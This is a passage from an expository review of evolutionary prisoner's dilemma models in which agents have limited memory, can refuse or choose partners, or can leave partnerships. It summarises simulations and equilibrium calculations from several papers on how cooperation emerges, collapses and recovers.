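Each generation in Cetin and Bingol's model lasts an average of 30 offers per pair. An agent's chance of reproducing is then proportional to its score minus the lowest score in the population, so the agent with the lowest score has no offspring. Five percent of offspring mutate, and a mutation replaces either the memory ratio or the defection rate with a random value between 0 and 1. Each run lasts 500 generations.

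With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, memory shrinks and defection takes over. The outcome can be very different with payoffs of 5, 4, −6 and −7. Refusing to play still yields 0, but this is now better than the −6 from mutual defection.

Suppose the population has 50 pure cooperators and 50 pure defectors, none with any memory. The table compares what an agent would earn over a generation with what it would earn if it alone could remember everyone. This simple calculation is not from the paper.

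| Agent | Payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 | Payoffs 5, 4, −6, −7 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator without memory | 4,410 | −4,620 |
| Cooperator with full memory | 4,410 | 5,530 |
| Defector without memory | 8,970 | −1,320 |
| Defector with full memory | 7,549 | 7,206 |

With the usual payoffs, memory causes defectors to miss out on points they could have earned from other defectors, so selection favours smaller memories among them. It also favours smaller memories among cooperators, which lose points when they misjudge one another.

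With the negative payoffs, cooperators and defectors both benefit from memory. A defector with full memory earns more than a cooperator with full memory, because it avoids other defectors while still exploiting cooperators that can't remember it. If everyone has full memory, defectors lose this advantage and earn −44, while cooperators still earn 5,530. The recovery of cooperation therefore depends partly on whether enough cooperators have large memories before defectors become too common.

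The effect of the negative payoffs, which Cetin and Bingol call a "threat", depends on how they compare with the payoff for refusing. Adding 7 to every payoff gives 12, 11, 1 and 0 for playing and 7 for refusing. This raises every agent's score by roughly the same amount, which the selection rule removes when it subtracts the lowest score. Selection would therefore work almost exactly as before, although no agent could lose points. A high enough payoff for refusing should favour memory just as much as the risk of losing points to an opponent does.

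### Why do memory and defection rise and fall?

With payoffs of 5, 4, −6 and −7, Cetin and Bingol describe a run in which memory and defection went through several cycles:

1. **Defectors lose their partners.** Agents started with random traits, so average memory was large enough for many of them to recognise defectors. Defectors could play few games, and cooperators with large memories took over. By about generation 20, almost every agent was a cooperator.
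2. **Memory shrinks.** With few defectors left to avoid, a large memory mainly led agents to refuse cooperators they had misjudged. Two agents that each cooperate 95 percent of the time earn an average of 3.5 per game, so if one refuses the other after their first game, each loses about 100 points over the remaining 29 offers. Cooperators with small memories had more offspring.
3. **Defectors return.** Once agents had little memory, they could no longer keep defectors out. A single pure defector among 99 pure cooperators without memory would earn 14,850, compared with 11,550 for each cooperator. Mutation produces about one new agent per generation with a defection rate above one half, so such a defector soon appears. Defection was rising by about generation 50.
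4. **Memory becomes valuable again.** As defectors spread, agents without memory lost more and more points. The few remaining cooperators with large memories, which Cetin and Bingol call "skeptic cooperators", could refuse defectors and keep playing each other. They filled the population again around generation 60.

The cycle repeated until there were too few skeptic cooperators to stop the defectors, which took over around generation 150. The population then moved towards large memories and constant defection, and it can stay in that state for a long time.

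A population of pure defectors with full memory resembles one in which everyone abstains, because each pair plays once and never again. Both agents lose 6 points in that game, and every agent ends up with −594. A single pure cooperator with full memory would earn −693, the lowest score, and so leave no offspring. But two such cooperators would earn −566 each, while the defectors would earn −572 each. As in the optional prisoner's dilemma, cooperation needs at least two cooperators to restart.

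A mutation gives an agent a random defection rate, and even an agent that cooperates 80 percent of the time may be refused after its first game. Two suitable cooperators are therefore unlikely to appear at the same time, which would explain why populations can get stuck in defection but sometimes escape.

### How much threat and greed can cooperation survive?

To compare many sets of payoffs, Cetin and Bingol describe them with a threat factor *a* and a greed factor *g*. Being defected on costs an agent *aT*, whatever it does itself, and defecting gains it *gT*, whatever its partner does. The payoffs are then:

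- R = (1 − *g*)T
- P = (1 − *a*)T
- S = (1 − *a* − *g*)T

For a prisoner's dilemma, *g* must be positive and smaller than *a*. The payoffs 5, 4, −6 and −7 correspond to *a* = 2.2 and *g* = 0.2. The usual payoffs don't fit this pattern, because defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector.

When *a* is above 1, P is negative and refusing to play gives a higher payoff than mutual defection. The two payoffs are equal when *a* is exactly 1, as in the donation game, where *g* is the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit. *The Impact of Coevolution and Abstention on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2017) reports a similar boundary in a model in which players can abstain and adjust their links to others. When the payoff for abstaining was no higher than for mutual defection, the results were much the same as without the option to abstain.

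Cetin and Bingol varied *a* from 0 to 5 and *g* from 0 to 1.1, and averaged the last 100 generations of 20 runs for each combination. Average memory jumped from its lowest levels to its highest as *a* rose above 1. Greed had no direct effect on memory, but cooperation vanished when *g* was above 0.5, even where agents had large memories. Moderate threat therefore helped cooperation only when greed was low.

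Too much threat also destroyed cooperation. No cooperation remained once *a* was above about 10 in runs of 500 generations, or about 20 in runs of 2,500 generations. Populations may need the extra time to escape from periods of defection.

The forgetting rule mattered most at moderate levels of threat and greed, where cooperation did better if agents forgot cooperators first than if they forgot at random. At higher levels, agents could remember almost everyone, so whom they forgot made little difference.

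### Why does a simple calculation allow far more threat?

Cetin and Bingol also calculated how much threat cooperators could withstand in ideal conditions. They assumed that all agents are pure cooperators or pure defectors, that everyone has full memory and that there are no mutations. Let *n* be the number of defectors and set T = 1.

A cooperator plays each of the other N − *n* − 1 cooperators τ times, but each defector only once:

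cooperator's score = τ(N − *n* − 1)(1 − *g*) + *n*(1 − *a* − *g*).

A defector plays each cooperator and each other defector once:

defector's score = (N − *n*) + (*n* − 1)(1 − *a*).

The threat factor almost cancels out when the two scores are compared. A cooperator meets *n* defectors and a defector meets *n* − 1, because it can't play itself, so the cooperator suffers just one more defection. Cooperators therefore score higher if

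*a* < (N − *n* − 1)(τ(1 − *g*) − 1) − *ng*.

The limit is highest, at (N − 2)(τ − 1), with a single defector and no greed. With 100 agents and 30 offers per pair, this is 2,842, compared with the 10 or 20 that cooperation survived in simulations. The formula also overestimates how much greed cooperation can survive. With 50 defectors and *a* = 2.2, cooperators score higher under the formula until *g* reaches about 0.93, but cooperation vanished above 0.5 in the simulations.

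The gap arises partly because the formula only compares scores in a fixed population. It shows that defectors would decline if everyone had full memory, but under selection agents evolve to lose their memory when defectors are rare. Mutation then brings defectors back when cooperation is most vulnerable, and the formula leaves out this part of the cycle.

The formula also leaves out agents that defect only some of the time. Others usually treat an agent that defects in 20 percent of its games as a cooperator, because they refuse it only if they remember it defecting at least half the time. If *a* is 10 and *g* is 0, its partner loses an average of 1 point per game and would lose nothing by refusing. A larger memory doesn't solve this problem, because the refusal rule is too lenient even when the agent's record is accurate.

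More generally, a pure cooperator gains by refusing any partner whose defection rate is above (1 − *g*)/*a*. For the payoffs 5, 4, −6 and −7, that is 36 percent, fairly close to the agents' cut-off of one half. At *a* = 10 and *g* = 0, it is only 10 percent. A lower cut-off might let cooperation survive more threat, though it would also make agents refuse more cooperators after a few unlucky games. Cetin and Bingol kept the cut-off fixed.

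Occasional defectors also benefit from the harm they do to others, because selection depends on relative scores. In the formula, a defector's advantage from not having to play itself is limited to one defection, but an agent that defects in 20 percent of its 30 games with each partner has a similar advantage worth about six defections. At high levels of threat, this advantage can matter even if the agent gains nothing directly from defecting.

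### What if memory has a cost?

Cetin and Bingol's model deducts nothing from an agent's payoff for having a larger memory, so memory shrinks only because of the games that agents refuse. Cetin and Bingol compare the process to the sea squirt, which digests its nervous system after settling on a rock. They also say their results support the theory that human brains shrank as life became safer. But a sea squirt saves energy by losing its nervous system, and the model includes no such saving.

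If memory did lower a player's payoff, selection would probably reduce memory size even faster when cooperators were common, leaving fewer skeptic cooperators to resist the next rise in defection. Brush, Brannstrom and Dieckmann (2018) found that discriminators, players who base their behaviour on what they know about others, have more difficulty stabilising cooperation when gathering and storing information lowers their payoff. They also found that giving discriminators more information can increase defection.

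Selection can favour longer memory when players use it to decide how to play instead of whom to refuse. Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *Small games and long memories promote cooperation*, simulated ten players whose strategies and memory length could evolve. Each player started with a memory of one round, and a mutation could add or remove a round. In two-player games, memory grew and cooperative strategies overtook defecting ones, even though the benefit of cooperating was only 1.2 times the cost.

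Longer memory didn't help a player invade a population whose strategy could resist every alternative. But such a population can drift to weaker strategies that do equally well for a time, and players with longer memories were better at invading those because they could punish more effectively. When all ten players took part in the same game, punishment was less effective, memory grew to only about two rounds in 50,000 generations, and defection remained more common than cooperation.

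When memory carried a penalty, memory in two-player games evolved to an intermediate length and cooperation rose less. Even without a penalty, it is unclear how long memories would become. According to *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity*, strategies that sustain cooperation and can't be outscored by their opponents become extremely rare among all possible strategies as memory gets longer, so mutation may seldom produce them.

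## What changes when agents choose whom to approach?

When agents can choose whom to approach, cooperators can look for each other instead of relying on random pairing, and cooperation usually evolves. But defectors can also look for agents that tolerate them, and agents that refuse too readily can end up with no partners.

In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with Choice and Refusal of Partners* (1994), Stanley, Ashlock and Tesfatsion found that mutual cooperation emerged faster when agents chose and refused partners than when everyone played everyone else. Ashlock and colleagues then studied a slightly simpler version of the model in more detail.

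### How an agent ranks its partners

Each round, an agent approaches the one from which it expects the highest payoff. It has to accept every offer from agents that meet its minimum tolerance, so a popular agent can play up to 29 games in a round. After each game, it updates its expectation of that partner:

new expectation = *w* × old expectation + (1 − *w*) × latest payoff.

The weight *w* determines how slowly old payoffs lose influence. In the standard version, *w* is 0.7, agents initially expect a payoff of 3 from everyone, and the minimum is 1.6. The table shows how expectations fall when a partner keeps defecting.

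| Games played | Expectation of a cooperator | Expectation of another defector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 1.47 (refuses from now on) | 1.98 |
| 3 | | 1.69 |
| 4 | | 1.48 (refuses from now on) |

An agent whose offer is refused receives a payoff of 1, which also counts toward what it expects from that partner. If a defector has exploited a cooperator twice, its expectation of that cooperator has risen from 3 to 4.02. When the cooperator then refuses to play, the defector's expectation falls to 3.11. This is still above the 3 it expects from a stranger, so it asks again. After a second refusal, it expects only 2.48 and tries someone else.

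An agent's score is its average payoff, counting refusals it receives and rounds it spends alone, which pay 1.6 each. When an agent refuses another, the refusal doesn't count toward its own average. Refusing a defector therefore protects the agent's own score, whereas in the models with random pairing it mainly helps others.

### What evolves

Unlike the agents with fixed cooperation probabilities, these agents can respond to a partner's moves. Each strategy is a machine with 16 internal states, though tit-for-tat would need only one. The current state and the partner's last move determine the agent's next move and next state. The agent keeps a separate state for each partner.

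The simulations start with 30 random machines. After 150 rounds, the 20 agents with the highest scores survive, and 10 offspring replace the rest. Higher-scoring survivors are more likely to become parents. The program cuts two parents' codes at a random point, swaps the ends, and mutates each move and each transition with a probability of 0.5 percent. All agents then start the next generation with no memory of each other.

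Ashlock and colleagues ran each setting 40 times, usually for 50 generations. Most populations ended up in one of three conditions.

| Outcome | Average payoff | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Agents cooperate from the start | About 3 | At almost every setting |
| Agents defect once or so against each partner, then cooperate | About 2.69 at the standard settings | Often at the standard settings, but rarely when agents expected less than 3 from strangers |
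| Agents defect until everyone refuses everyone | Close to the payoff for being alone | Mainly when *w* was 0.5 or less, the minimum was 2.2 or more, or the refusal payoff was 2.25 or more |

Full cooperation was usually the most common outcome, and many populations approached it within 15 generations. Defecting three or more times before cooperating was rare, perhaps because partners often stop playing by then. Four batches of 40 runs at the standard settings gave somewhat different results, so an uncommon outcome may not appear in 40 runs.

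When agents chose partners at random and couldn't refuse, many populations never reached full cooperation. A few of these ended in full defection, and the rest settled at many levels of cooperation in between. Choice and refusal together raised average payoffs and left fewer possible outcomes.

That comparison doesn't separate the effects of choice and refusal, but the runs with a very low minimum come close. With a minimum of 0.4, two defectors never refuse each other, because their expectations never fall below 1. A cooperator refuses a constant defector only after six games. Average payoffs across the 40 runs were about as high as at the standard minimum, but they varied more, and some populations earned only about 1. Choice seems to account for much of the gain in cooperation, while refusal prevents some of the worst outcomes.

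### Why do some populations end up isolated?

Isolated populations tend to appear when a cooperator permanently refuses a partner after a single defection. At the standard *w* of 0.7, one defection lowers the cooperator's expectation of that partner from 3 to 2.1, so it refuses if its minimum acceptable expectation is above 2.1. With the standard minimum of 1.6, one defection is enough when *w* is below 0.53.

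When Ashlock and colleagues raised the minimum, they also raised the payoff for being alone to match it. With a minimum of 2.8, that payoff was almost as high as the one for mutual cooperation, so those runs can't show that intolerance alone causes isolation. The experiments with a low *w* are better evidence, because the payoff for being alone was still only 1.6.

As in the optional prisoner's dilemma, a single cooperator often can't restart cooperation, so the starting population matters. On average, only about 1.5 of 30 random 16-state machines always cooperate with a copy of themselves, compared with 7.5 of 30 one-state machines. No isolated populations appeared with one-state machines. Ashlock and colleagues also found none when they doubled the population to 60 and lengthened each generation to 400 rounds, at two values of *w* that had produced isolation among 30 agents.

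Isolation also depends on the payoff agents initially expect from strangers. If they expect less than 3, each cooperative game raises the payoff they expect from that partner, so they can later tolerate a defection they would not have tolerated at the start. With *w* at 0.6 and a minimum of 1.6, isolated populations appeared when agents initially expected 1.90 or 2.05, but not when they expected 2.10 or 2.20. The boundary is close to 2.07, the lowest initial expectation at which a partner can cooperate twice, defect once and still be acceptable. Populations did not usually become isolated when agents refused strangers who defected in the first game, as long as two cooperative games made the agents more tolerant.

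A high refusal payoff causes isolation in another way. When it is 2.75, an agent gets much more from being turned down than from mutual defection, and repeated refusals never lower its expectation below the minimum. Defectors can exploit a new cooperator and then keep receiving refusal payoffs when it turns them down. When the refusal payoff was 3, only one population in 40 became cooperative.

Only the rejected agent receives the refusal payoff here, so raising it makes a bad reputation with potential partners less harmful. In Cetin and Bingol's evolutionary model, both agents receive it. This difference explains the apparent contradiction with their finding that cooperation could survive only if refusal had a higher payoff than mutual defection.

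Ashlock and colleagues also let the minimum evolve, in 196 runs of 2,000 generations. It rose to an average of about 2.1, the point above which one defection against a cooperator ends the partnership. When *w* evolved instead, its average stayed below 0.53, which has the same effect. Agents became less tolerant, but average payoffs were lower than with the standard fixed values, partly because more populations became isolated. In Cetin and Bingol's model with the usual payoffs, selection instead removed the memory agents needed to refuse anyone. The models may differ because of their scoring, since refusing a bad partner in Ashlock and colleagues' model raises an agent's own average.

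### How exploiters find and keep victims

An agent that can choose its partners can return to whoever is easiest to exploit. Ashlock and colleagues report that predatory agents in the earlier simulations formed long relationships with victims by defecting only as often as the refusal rule allowed.

The updating formula can be used to calculate how often an agent can defect without being refused, though the paper doesn't include this calculation. At the standard settings, an agent that defects in every third game with an unconditional cooperator earns an average of 3.67 per game, and its victim earns 2. The victim's expected payoff never falls below 1.63, so it never refuses to play. The exploiter's expected payoff stays above 3, so it has no reason to approach anyone else. If it defected in every second game, the victim would refuse it after the third defection.

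The victim can make its own offers to better partners, but it can't turn down an acceptable agent just because others are better. A retaliatory strategy, such as tit-for-tat, would make this exploitation less profitable.

Choice can also help a cooperator that others exploit. Ashlock and colleagues describe populations of "Bobs", which defect in their first game with each partner and then cooperate. A mutation sometimes produces a "Raquel", which always cooperates.

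1. After two Bobs defect against each other, each expects 2.4 from the other. Both prefer strangers, from whom they still expect 3, so they keep searching and keep defecting.
2. A Bob that meets Raquel earns 5, and its expectation rises to 3.6. It approaches her in every later round and cooperates from then on.
3. Raquel earns 0 from each Bob once and 3 in every later game. If the Bobs take ten rounds on average to find her, she plays about 4,000 games and averages about 2.98, which is more than the Bobs earn.
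4. Raquel has the highest score, so her type multiplies. Each Bob can now earn 5 from every Raquel it meets.
5. Once there are enough Raquels, the Bobs score higher. Most or all of the Raquels then disappear, and the population returns to mutual first-game defections until another one appears.

During this cycle, the population's average score sometimes rises slightly above 3, even though two players can never earn more than 6 between them in a game. This happens because each player's score is the average of the payoffs it receives. A Raquel's losses are spread over many games, while a Bob's gains are spread over far fewer.

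The cycle may therefore depend on the scoring rule. If agents reproduced according to their total points, the first Raquel would far outscore the Bobs because she plays many more games. The cycle was also much less frequent when the program broke ties between agents at random instead of favouring those that had ranked higher before.

### Fading payoffs and limited memory slots

The weight *w* and a limit on memory size both make an agent lose information, but they have different effects. With *w* at 0.7, a payoff loses half its influence after about two more games with the same partner, but its influence doesn't fade while the two aren't playing. An agent that refuses a partner therefore keeps the same low expectation of that partner for the rest of the generation.

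An agent with a fixed number of memory slots loses whole records instead, so it can later accept a partner it once refused. The table compares Ashlock and colleagues' standard agents with the agents in Cinar and Bingol's model.

| Situation | Expected payoffs with *w* = 0.7 | Counts in a limited number of slots |
|---|---|---|
| A partner defects against a cooperator in their first game | The cooperator continues to accept it | The cooperator refuses it until it forgets the record |
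| A partner cooperates 20 times and then always defects | The cooperator refuses it after 2 defections | The cooperator refuses it after 20 defections, if it has kept the record |
| An agent has refused a partner | It refuses for the rest of the generation | It may accept again after forgetting the record |

Fading, or giving older games less weight, is useful when partners can change their behaviour, because their latest moves are then more informative. If each partner cooperates with a fixed probability, old games are just as informative as new ones, and fading loses useful evidence.

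Ashlock and colleagues didn't combine partner choice with a limit on how many other agents an agent can remember. With both, the best forgetting rule might differ from the best one under random pairing, because an agent that has to find its own partners needs to remember at least a few good ones. It would also need to remember defectors that might approach it, leaving less room to remember good partners.

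### Matching buyers with sellers

An agent in Ashlock and colleagues' model makes only one offer per round, even if the other agent refuses. Tesfatsion (1998), in *Gale-Shapley Matching in an Evolutionary Trade Network Game*, studied markets in which rejected agents can try someone else before trading begins. The matching procedure extends one that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962:

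1. Each buyer makes offers to the acceptable sellers from which it expects the most, up to a fixed number of offers.
2. Each seller provisionally keeps the best acceptable offers it has room for and refuses the rest.
3. Buyers redirect refused offers to the next-best acceptable sellers that haven't yet refused them.
4. When no new offers arrive, sellers accept the offers they have kept.

Tesfatsion's *A Trade Network Game with Endogenous Partner Selection* proves that the resulting matches are stable in every round, meaning that no buyer and seller would both rather trade with each other than keep their current partners. But the proof takes the traders' current expectations as given, and those expectations depend on past behaviour, so they change as behaviour evolves.

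Each trade is a prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs reduced by 1.6, so mutual cooperation yields 1.4, while being alone yields 0. A buyer whose offer is refused loses 0.5. Each trader initially expects 1.4 from every other trader, then updates this to the plain average of that initial value and the payoffs received from that partner. Traders refuse anyone from whom they expect less than 0. Tesfatsion ran each market 20 times for 50 generations, with 24 traders that each used a 16-state machine.

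The table shows the results for markets with 12 buyers and 12 sellers. The payoffs are averages for the main group of cooperative runs.

| Offers per buyer | Offers a seller can accept | Cooperative runs | Buyers' payoff | Sellers' payoff | Runs with everyone isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 25% | 1.39 | 1.02 | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 80% | 1.07 | 1.34 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 55% | 0.30 | 1.35 | 30% |
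| 12 | 1 | 35% | 0.31 | 1.37 | 45% |

When sellers had room for every offer, buyers exploited them in the other 75 percent of runs. In those runs, 97 percent of buyers defected without provocation, and buyers earned 1.74 on average while sellers earned 0.35. Buyers kept returning to a few sellers that tolerated defection, and 40 percent of sellers ended up without lasting partners.

Selection sustained the exploitation because buyers and sellers evolved separately. A seller that let buyers exploit it earned little, but still more than sellers that nobody approached, so it had more offspring and the next generation of buyers again found sellers to exploit. When all 24 traders could both buy and sell, they evolved as one population, and a strategy that did worse than its exploiters soon disappeared. In 90 percent of the runs with such traders and enough room for all offers, play was almost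 entirely cooperative.

Cooperation didn't guarantee high payoffs. When buyers could make two offers each but sellers could accept only one, sellers had to refuse at least half of the offers, and cooperative buyers earned 0.30. Buyers can't tell whether a seller refuses them because it is full or because it distrusts them. After three refusals and no trades, the payoff a buyer expects from a seller falls from 1.4 to −0.025, and the buyer stops approaching that seller. In the cooperative runs of this market, 19 percent of buyers ended up isolated, mostly through bad luck with refusals.

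Shortages of places also made the whole market more likely to collapse. If buyers are unlikely to form lasting partnerships however they behave, they have less to lose by defecting in the first trade. Other traders then refuse them for defecting as well as because of the shortage. In a market with eight buyers, eight sellers and eight traders that could do both, everyone became isolated in 75 percent of runs when places were scarcest.

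## Can cooperation last when agents can leave and start again with strangers?

Cooperation can evolve even if agents remember only their current partner and know nothing about new ones. But at least some agents have to start new partnerships by defecting, and in simulations cooperation keeps breaking down and re-emerging.

In Ashlock and colleagues' model, agents keep records of everyone they have played, so a defector gradually runs out of partners. Without such records, a defector can leave and find new partners who don't know it defected. *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara, 2008) gives the examples of a worker who shirks, quits and finds a new employer, and a borrower who defaults and moves to another city.

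In the basic model, two partners play a round and then each decides whether to stay. If both stay, they play again with probability δ, because outside causes can also end the partnership. Agents without a partner form new pairs at random before the next round, so they find new partners without missing a round or losing any payoff in the search.

### Why can't everyone cooperate from the first round?

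Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara proved that no equilibrium has every agent cooperating in the first round of every partnership. In an equilibrium, no agent could earn more by switching strategies. But if everyone cooperated in the first round, an agent could earn more by defecting, leaving, and doing the same to the next partner. With the usual payoffs, that agent would earn 5 in every round, while the others could average at most 3.

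The proof holds no matter how the victims would have responded, because the exploiter leaves before the next round. Universal tit-for-tat is therefore no longer an equilibrium once agents can leave.

Universal defection, by contrast, is always an equilibrium. If everyone else defects and leaves after one round, an agent that cooperates only lowers its own payoff.

### Opening each partnership with defection

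Agents can protect themselves by making new partnerships less rewarding than old ones. Suppose every agent defects in the first round with a new partner, cooperates from the second round on, and leaves if its partner defects after the first round. An exploiter then has to sit through a round of mutual defection with each new partner before it can exploit them.

The following calculation uses the donation game to show when this is enough. A player who cooperates gives up 1 point to give the other player *b* points. Each player therefore gets *b* − 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets *b*.

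1. An agent that follows the strategy earns 0 in first rounds and *b* − 1 in later ones. On average, a share 1 − δ of its rounds are first rounds, so it earns δ(*b* − 1) per round.
2. A serial exploiter defects in the first two rounds and leaves. The partnership reaches the second round with probability δ, so the exploiter earns an average of δ*b* from each partner over an average of 1 + δ rounds. That is δ*b*/(1 + δ) per round.
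3. The exploiter earns no more than the others if δ(*b* − 1) is at least δ*b*/(1 + δ), which simplifies to **δ(*b* − 1) ≥ 1**.

If agents can't leave, they can punish a defection by defecting for the rest of the partnership. A defector then gains 1 once and loses *b* − 1 in each later round. There are δ/(1 − δ) later rounds on average, so the threat deters defection if **δ*b* ≥ 1**. With *b* = 3, δ must be at least 1/3 when agents can't leave, compared with at least 1/2 when they can.

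Agents can resist exploiters at lower values of δ by defecting for longer at the start. With *n* opening defections, the same reasoning gives the condition

(*b* − 1)(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ) ≥ 1.

| Opening defections | Lowest δ if *b* = 3 | Lowest δ if *b* = 2 | Average payoff if *b* = 3 and δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Never enough | 1.60 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 1.02 |

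As the opening gets longer, the lowest δ approaches the limit for permanent retaliation, which is 1/3 for *b* = 3 and 1/2 for *b* = 2. But agents also give up more of the 2 points per round they could earn by always cooperating.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, having new partners defect once before they cooperate is never quite enough to deter exploitation. When partnerships can last a long time, an exploiter that keeps moving to new partners alternates between payoffs of 1 and 5 and so averages 3, as much as each member of a pair that always cooperates. Two opening defections lower the exploiter's average to 2.33 and are enough to deter exploitation if δ is at least about 0.62.

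Economists call these opening rounds a trust-building phase, although players build trust by staying with their partners rather than by defecting. Information about strangers can shorten this phase. According to *Voluntarily Separable Prisoner's Dilemma with Reference Letters*, even letters whose content nobody can verify can shorten it.

Evolution may produce longer openings than agents need. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, studied agents that each follow a fixed sequence of moves and then repeat the last move forever. If two partners' moves differ, they restart their sequences with each other instead of leaving.

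With the usual payoffs and very long interactions, a cooperative sequence is stable only if it starts with at least two defections. After the first two moves, cooperation and defection can come in any order, as long as the sequence ends in cooperation. Sixteen seven-move sequences fit this pattern, and only one has cooperation in every round from the third on.

That sequence earns the most when everyone uses it, but each of the others exploits it at some point. In simulations that started from 100,000 random mixes, populations most often settled on sequences with longer openings. The most rewarding sequence won less often as the sequences got longer.

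### Can some agents cooperate at once?

Most agents can cooperate in the first round if a few do not. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara give an example with payoffs of 55 for mutual cooperation, 60 for exploiting a cooperator, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for being exploited. The chance that a partnership continues is about 0.9. Some agents cooperate from the first round, and the others defect once at the start. Both types leave if a partner's move differs from their own.

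In the stable mix, nearly nine in ten of the agents looking for a partner cooperate at once, and the rest open with a defection. By the paper's formulas, both types earn about 54 per round, compared with about 50 if everyone opened with a defection. An agent that exploited each partner and left would earn 60 from most strangers but nothing from those that open with a defection, and would average slightly less than either type. That risk discourages agents from exploiting their partner and leaving. These mixed equilibria require suitable payoffs and a high enough δ.

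Cooperation can also survive among agents that never change their moves. In *Leave and let leave* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo, 2014), each agent either always cooperates or always defects. Its strategy also determines whether it stays after a partner cooperates and whether it stays after a partner defects, which gives eight strategies. The most important is to cooperate and leave only defectors. Schuessler studied much the same strategy in 1989 under the name CONCO, and Hayashi called it "Out-for-Tat" in 1993.

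The "Walk Away" strategy, which Aktipis studied in 2004, is a version for agents that move around. *Principles of cooperation across systems* compares it to the way foraging animals stay where things are good and otherwise leave. In Aktipis's model, pairs of cooperators stay together while pairs that include an exploiter break up, so exploiters spend more time alone.

Izquierdo and colleagues simulated 400 agents with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. When agents died, new ones copied successful strategies, but 5 percent received a random strategy. The outcome depended on how long agents lived:

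- If they lived for fewer than about 9 rounds on average, cooperation almost disappeared.
- Between about 9 and 38 rounds, populations could be either cooperative or uncooperative, and sometimes switched between the two.
- Above about 38 rounds, cooperation took hold whatever the starting population.

Fewer mutations made it harder to escape defection. With a mutation rate of 1 percent, lifetimes had to exceed about 182 rounds for cooperation to develop from every starting point.

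Defectors never disappeared, but they played in a smaller share of games than their share of the agents looking for a partner. With an average lifetime of 20 rounds and almost no mutation, the paper's formula implies that cooperators make up 61 percent of the agents looking for a partner, but that both partners cooperate in 86 percent of pairs because cooperative pairs last longer. In simulations with 5 percent mutation, both partners cooperated in 68 percent of pairs.

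Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2016) likewise found that cooperators and defectors can coexist if players leave partners who defect (*Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation*).

### Does the option to leave increase cooperation?

The option to leave helps defectors escape punishment and cooperators escape defectors. *Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025) tests which effect is larger by simulating the same population with and without this option.

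The population had 100 agents. Each strategy was a machine with internal states, similar to those in Ashlock and colleagues' model, and mutations could make it more complex. In one set of simulations, each state made the agent either cooperate or defect. In the other, any state except the first could instead make it leave. New partners knew nothing about each other.

Graser and colleagues varied δ from 0.01 to 0.95 and the benefit *b* from 1 to 6 times the cost. Cooperation was at least as common with the option to leave as without it at every combination, and 42 percent more common on average. That average depends on the range tested, and would be larger if *b* only went up to 5 and smaller if it went up to 7.

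They identify two causes. Cooperators end up playing mostly with each other, and populations escape from universal defection sooner.

#### Cooperators stay together

When cooperators stay together and other pairs break up, the agents looking for a new partner are not a random sample of the population. Suppose half the agents are serial exploiters and the other half open with one defection, then cooperate and leave defectors. With δ = 0.8, exploiters make up 62.5 percent of the agents looking for a partner, so an exploiter that leaves is more likely to meet another exploiter than a victim.

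To see how this affects payoffs, Graser and colleagues compared two strategies that defect in the first round and then cooperate. If a partner defects after the first round, one strategy leaves and the other stays and defects for the rest of the partnership. The table shows how each strategy performs in a population where everyone else always defects and never leaves. The figures are a calculation for *b* = 3 and δ = 0.8, not results from the paper. The lead is the cooperators' average payoff minus the defectors'.

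| Share of defectors | Cooperators' rounds with each other if they leave defectors | Lead if they leave | Lead if they retaliate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 74% | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| 80% | 52% | 0.45 | 0.10 |

Retaliating works better than leaving when defectors are rare, because it keeps each defector in a partnership where it earns nothing more. A cooperator that leaves frees the defector to exploit someone else. But when defectors are common, cooperators that retaliate spend most of their time in mutual defection, while those that leave can find each other.

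When cooperators that leave defectors compete in the same population with cooperators that stay and retaliate, leaving is better unless defectors are very common. A cooperator that stays with a defector and retaliates earns 0 per round. One that leaves risks losing 1 point to another defector, but may find a cooperative partner and earn 2 points per round for a long time. With *b* = 3 and δ = 0.8, leaving has the higher expected payoff unless more than about 91 percent of the available strangers are defectors. Graser and colleagues proved that whenever retaliating is better than leaving, defectors are already on course to take over.

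Cooperators also benefit if defectors stay with each other instead of leaving. In the earlier example with equal numbers of each type, this lowers the share of defectors among available strangers from 62.5 to 50 percent. In *Defectors' intolerance of others promotes cooperation in the repeated public goods game*, Křivan and Cressman (2020) similarly found that cooperation in larger groups did best when the only groups that chose to stay together were those whose members all behaved alike.

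#### Universal defection ends sooner

A rare cooperator can't do well among agents that always defect, so two mutations usually have to occur in turn. The first has no effect on payoffs and spreads by chance, and the second then benefits from it. The option to leave adds a new way for this to happen:

1. In a population that always defects, a mutant defects once and then leaves. It earns 0 like everyone else, so its strategy can spread by chance until everyone uses it.
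2. A second mutant defects once, stays if its partner does, and then cooperates. The other agents leave before they can exploit it, so it loses nothing by being willing to cooperate.
3. When two of these second mutants meet, they stay together and earn *b* − 1 in every later round. They do better than the rest of the population, so their strategy spreads.

This can happen at any δ above 0. If agents can't leave, the first mutation has to make them return cooperation, and the second mutant then has to cooperate first. The second mutant loses 1 point before its partner responds, so it gains overall only if δ*b* is above 1.

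The new cooperators may not last. If δ(*b* − 1) is below 1, serial exploiters can invade them directly. But in Graser and colleagues' simulations, populations spent less time on average in universal defection when agents could leave, and this raised average cooperation.

### Why does cooperation break down again?

Every cooperative equilibrium in this model has the same weakness as a population playing tit-for-tat, because a mutant that never punishes earns as much as the others while everyone cooperates. If the population's strategy is to defect once at the start of each partnership and then leave any partner who defects later, such a mutant would also defect once at the start, but then cooperate forever, whatever its partner does.

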